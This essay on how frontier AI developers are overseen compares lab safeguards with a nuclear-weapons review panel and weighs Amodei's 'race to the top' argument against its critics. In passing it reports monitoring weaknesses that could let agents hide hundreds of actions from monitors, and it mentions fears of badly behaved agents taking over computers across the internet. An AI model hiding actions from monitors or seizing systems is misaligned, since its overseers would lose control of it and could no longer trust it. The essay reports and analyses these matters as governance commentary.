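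The panel wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to review each other's warheads, since a rival laboratory has the knowledge to find faults and no reason to hide them. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each tested the other's public models. Trade secrets make this difficult for unreleased models. Anthropic withholds most details of its models' design even from METR, partly because METR's staff may also work with competitors.

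An evaluator who finds a serious problem at Anthropic can publish it but cannot stop the model. The panel's red teams could have appealed to cabinet secretaries, but the evaluator has nobody comparable to turn to. Publication can still have an effect, as the press report on the SRAM-A probably did, and METR can now publish a problem without waiting for a leak.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not supply a higher authority. An auditor's warning might reach a company's directors, who also answer to its shareholders. Amodei has since called for a law that would let regulators block both the release of a dangerous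 model and its use or training inside the company. That would come much closer to what the panel proposed.

In an October review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the review was published. Reviewers with a right to inspect the repairs first could have delayed the restart, though the delay would have been unnecessary if the repairs were sound.

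OpenAI has come closest to the panel's rule on the burden of proof in its daily operations. In August it began to treat Astra as potentially Critical because it could not rule this out. It has also told staff that they should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in the dispute over the SRAM-A. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria.

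The decision to release a model is different, because the developer has to convince only itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no outside body had to agree. OpenAI has proposed safety cases, in which a developer makes a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This would put the burden of proof on those claiming safety, as the panel wanted, but only if someone outside the company could reject the case. A safety case made in good faith could still be wrong, as the weapons laboratories' early computer models of accidents were.

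### Must a careful company stay at the frontier?

Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to keep building leading models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the danger depends mostly on how developers build AI, so a careful developer can reduce it by setting an example. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

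He admits that a company in the lead can influence others more, but that its progress also speeds up the whole field. He says this strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

Critics give that admission more weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If a company can set an example from second place, it also has less reason to insist on being first. In January, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he had criticised Amodei for saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

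Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now says researchers can learn a lot from current models and that more time would help. He fears that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet.

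Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI had already been paying outside organisations to examine its models for years, so Anthropic's example may have mattered less than the Hugging Face break-in, which made such scrutiny harder to refuse.

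Anthropic's policy is evidence against the claim that its presence makes the industry safer. The company was supposed to improve its rivals' rules, but it gave up its promise to pause because less careful competitors might not do the same. The incident reports of 2026 cannot show whether the industry would be safer without Anthropic, because there is no such industry to compare with.

Governments have given the companies little help in slowing down together. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call and that China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. He also mentions a suspicion that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's IPO. He thinks American developers could slow down without losing their lead, because China is too far behind. If he is right, fear of China justifies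 less haste than Amodei's argument implies, though it would still be a reason not to stop for years.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would change his mind. Since February, the company's policy has no longer set a level of danger at which it must pause whatever its competitors do.
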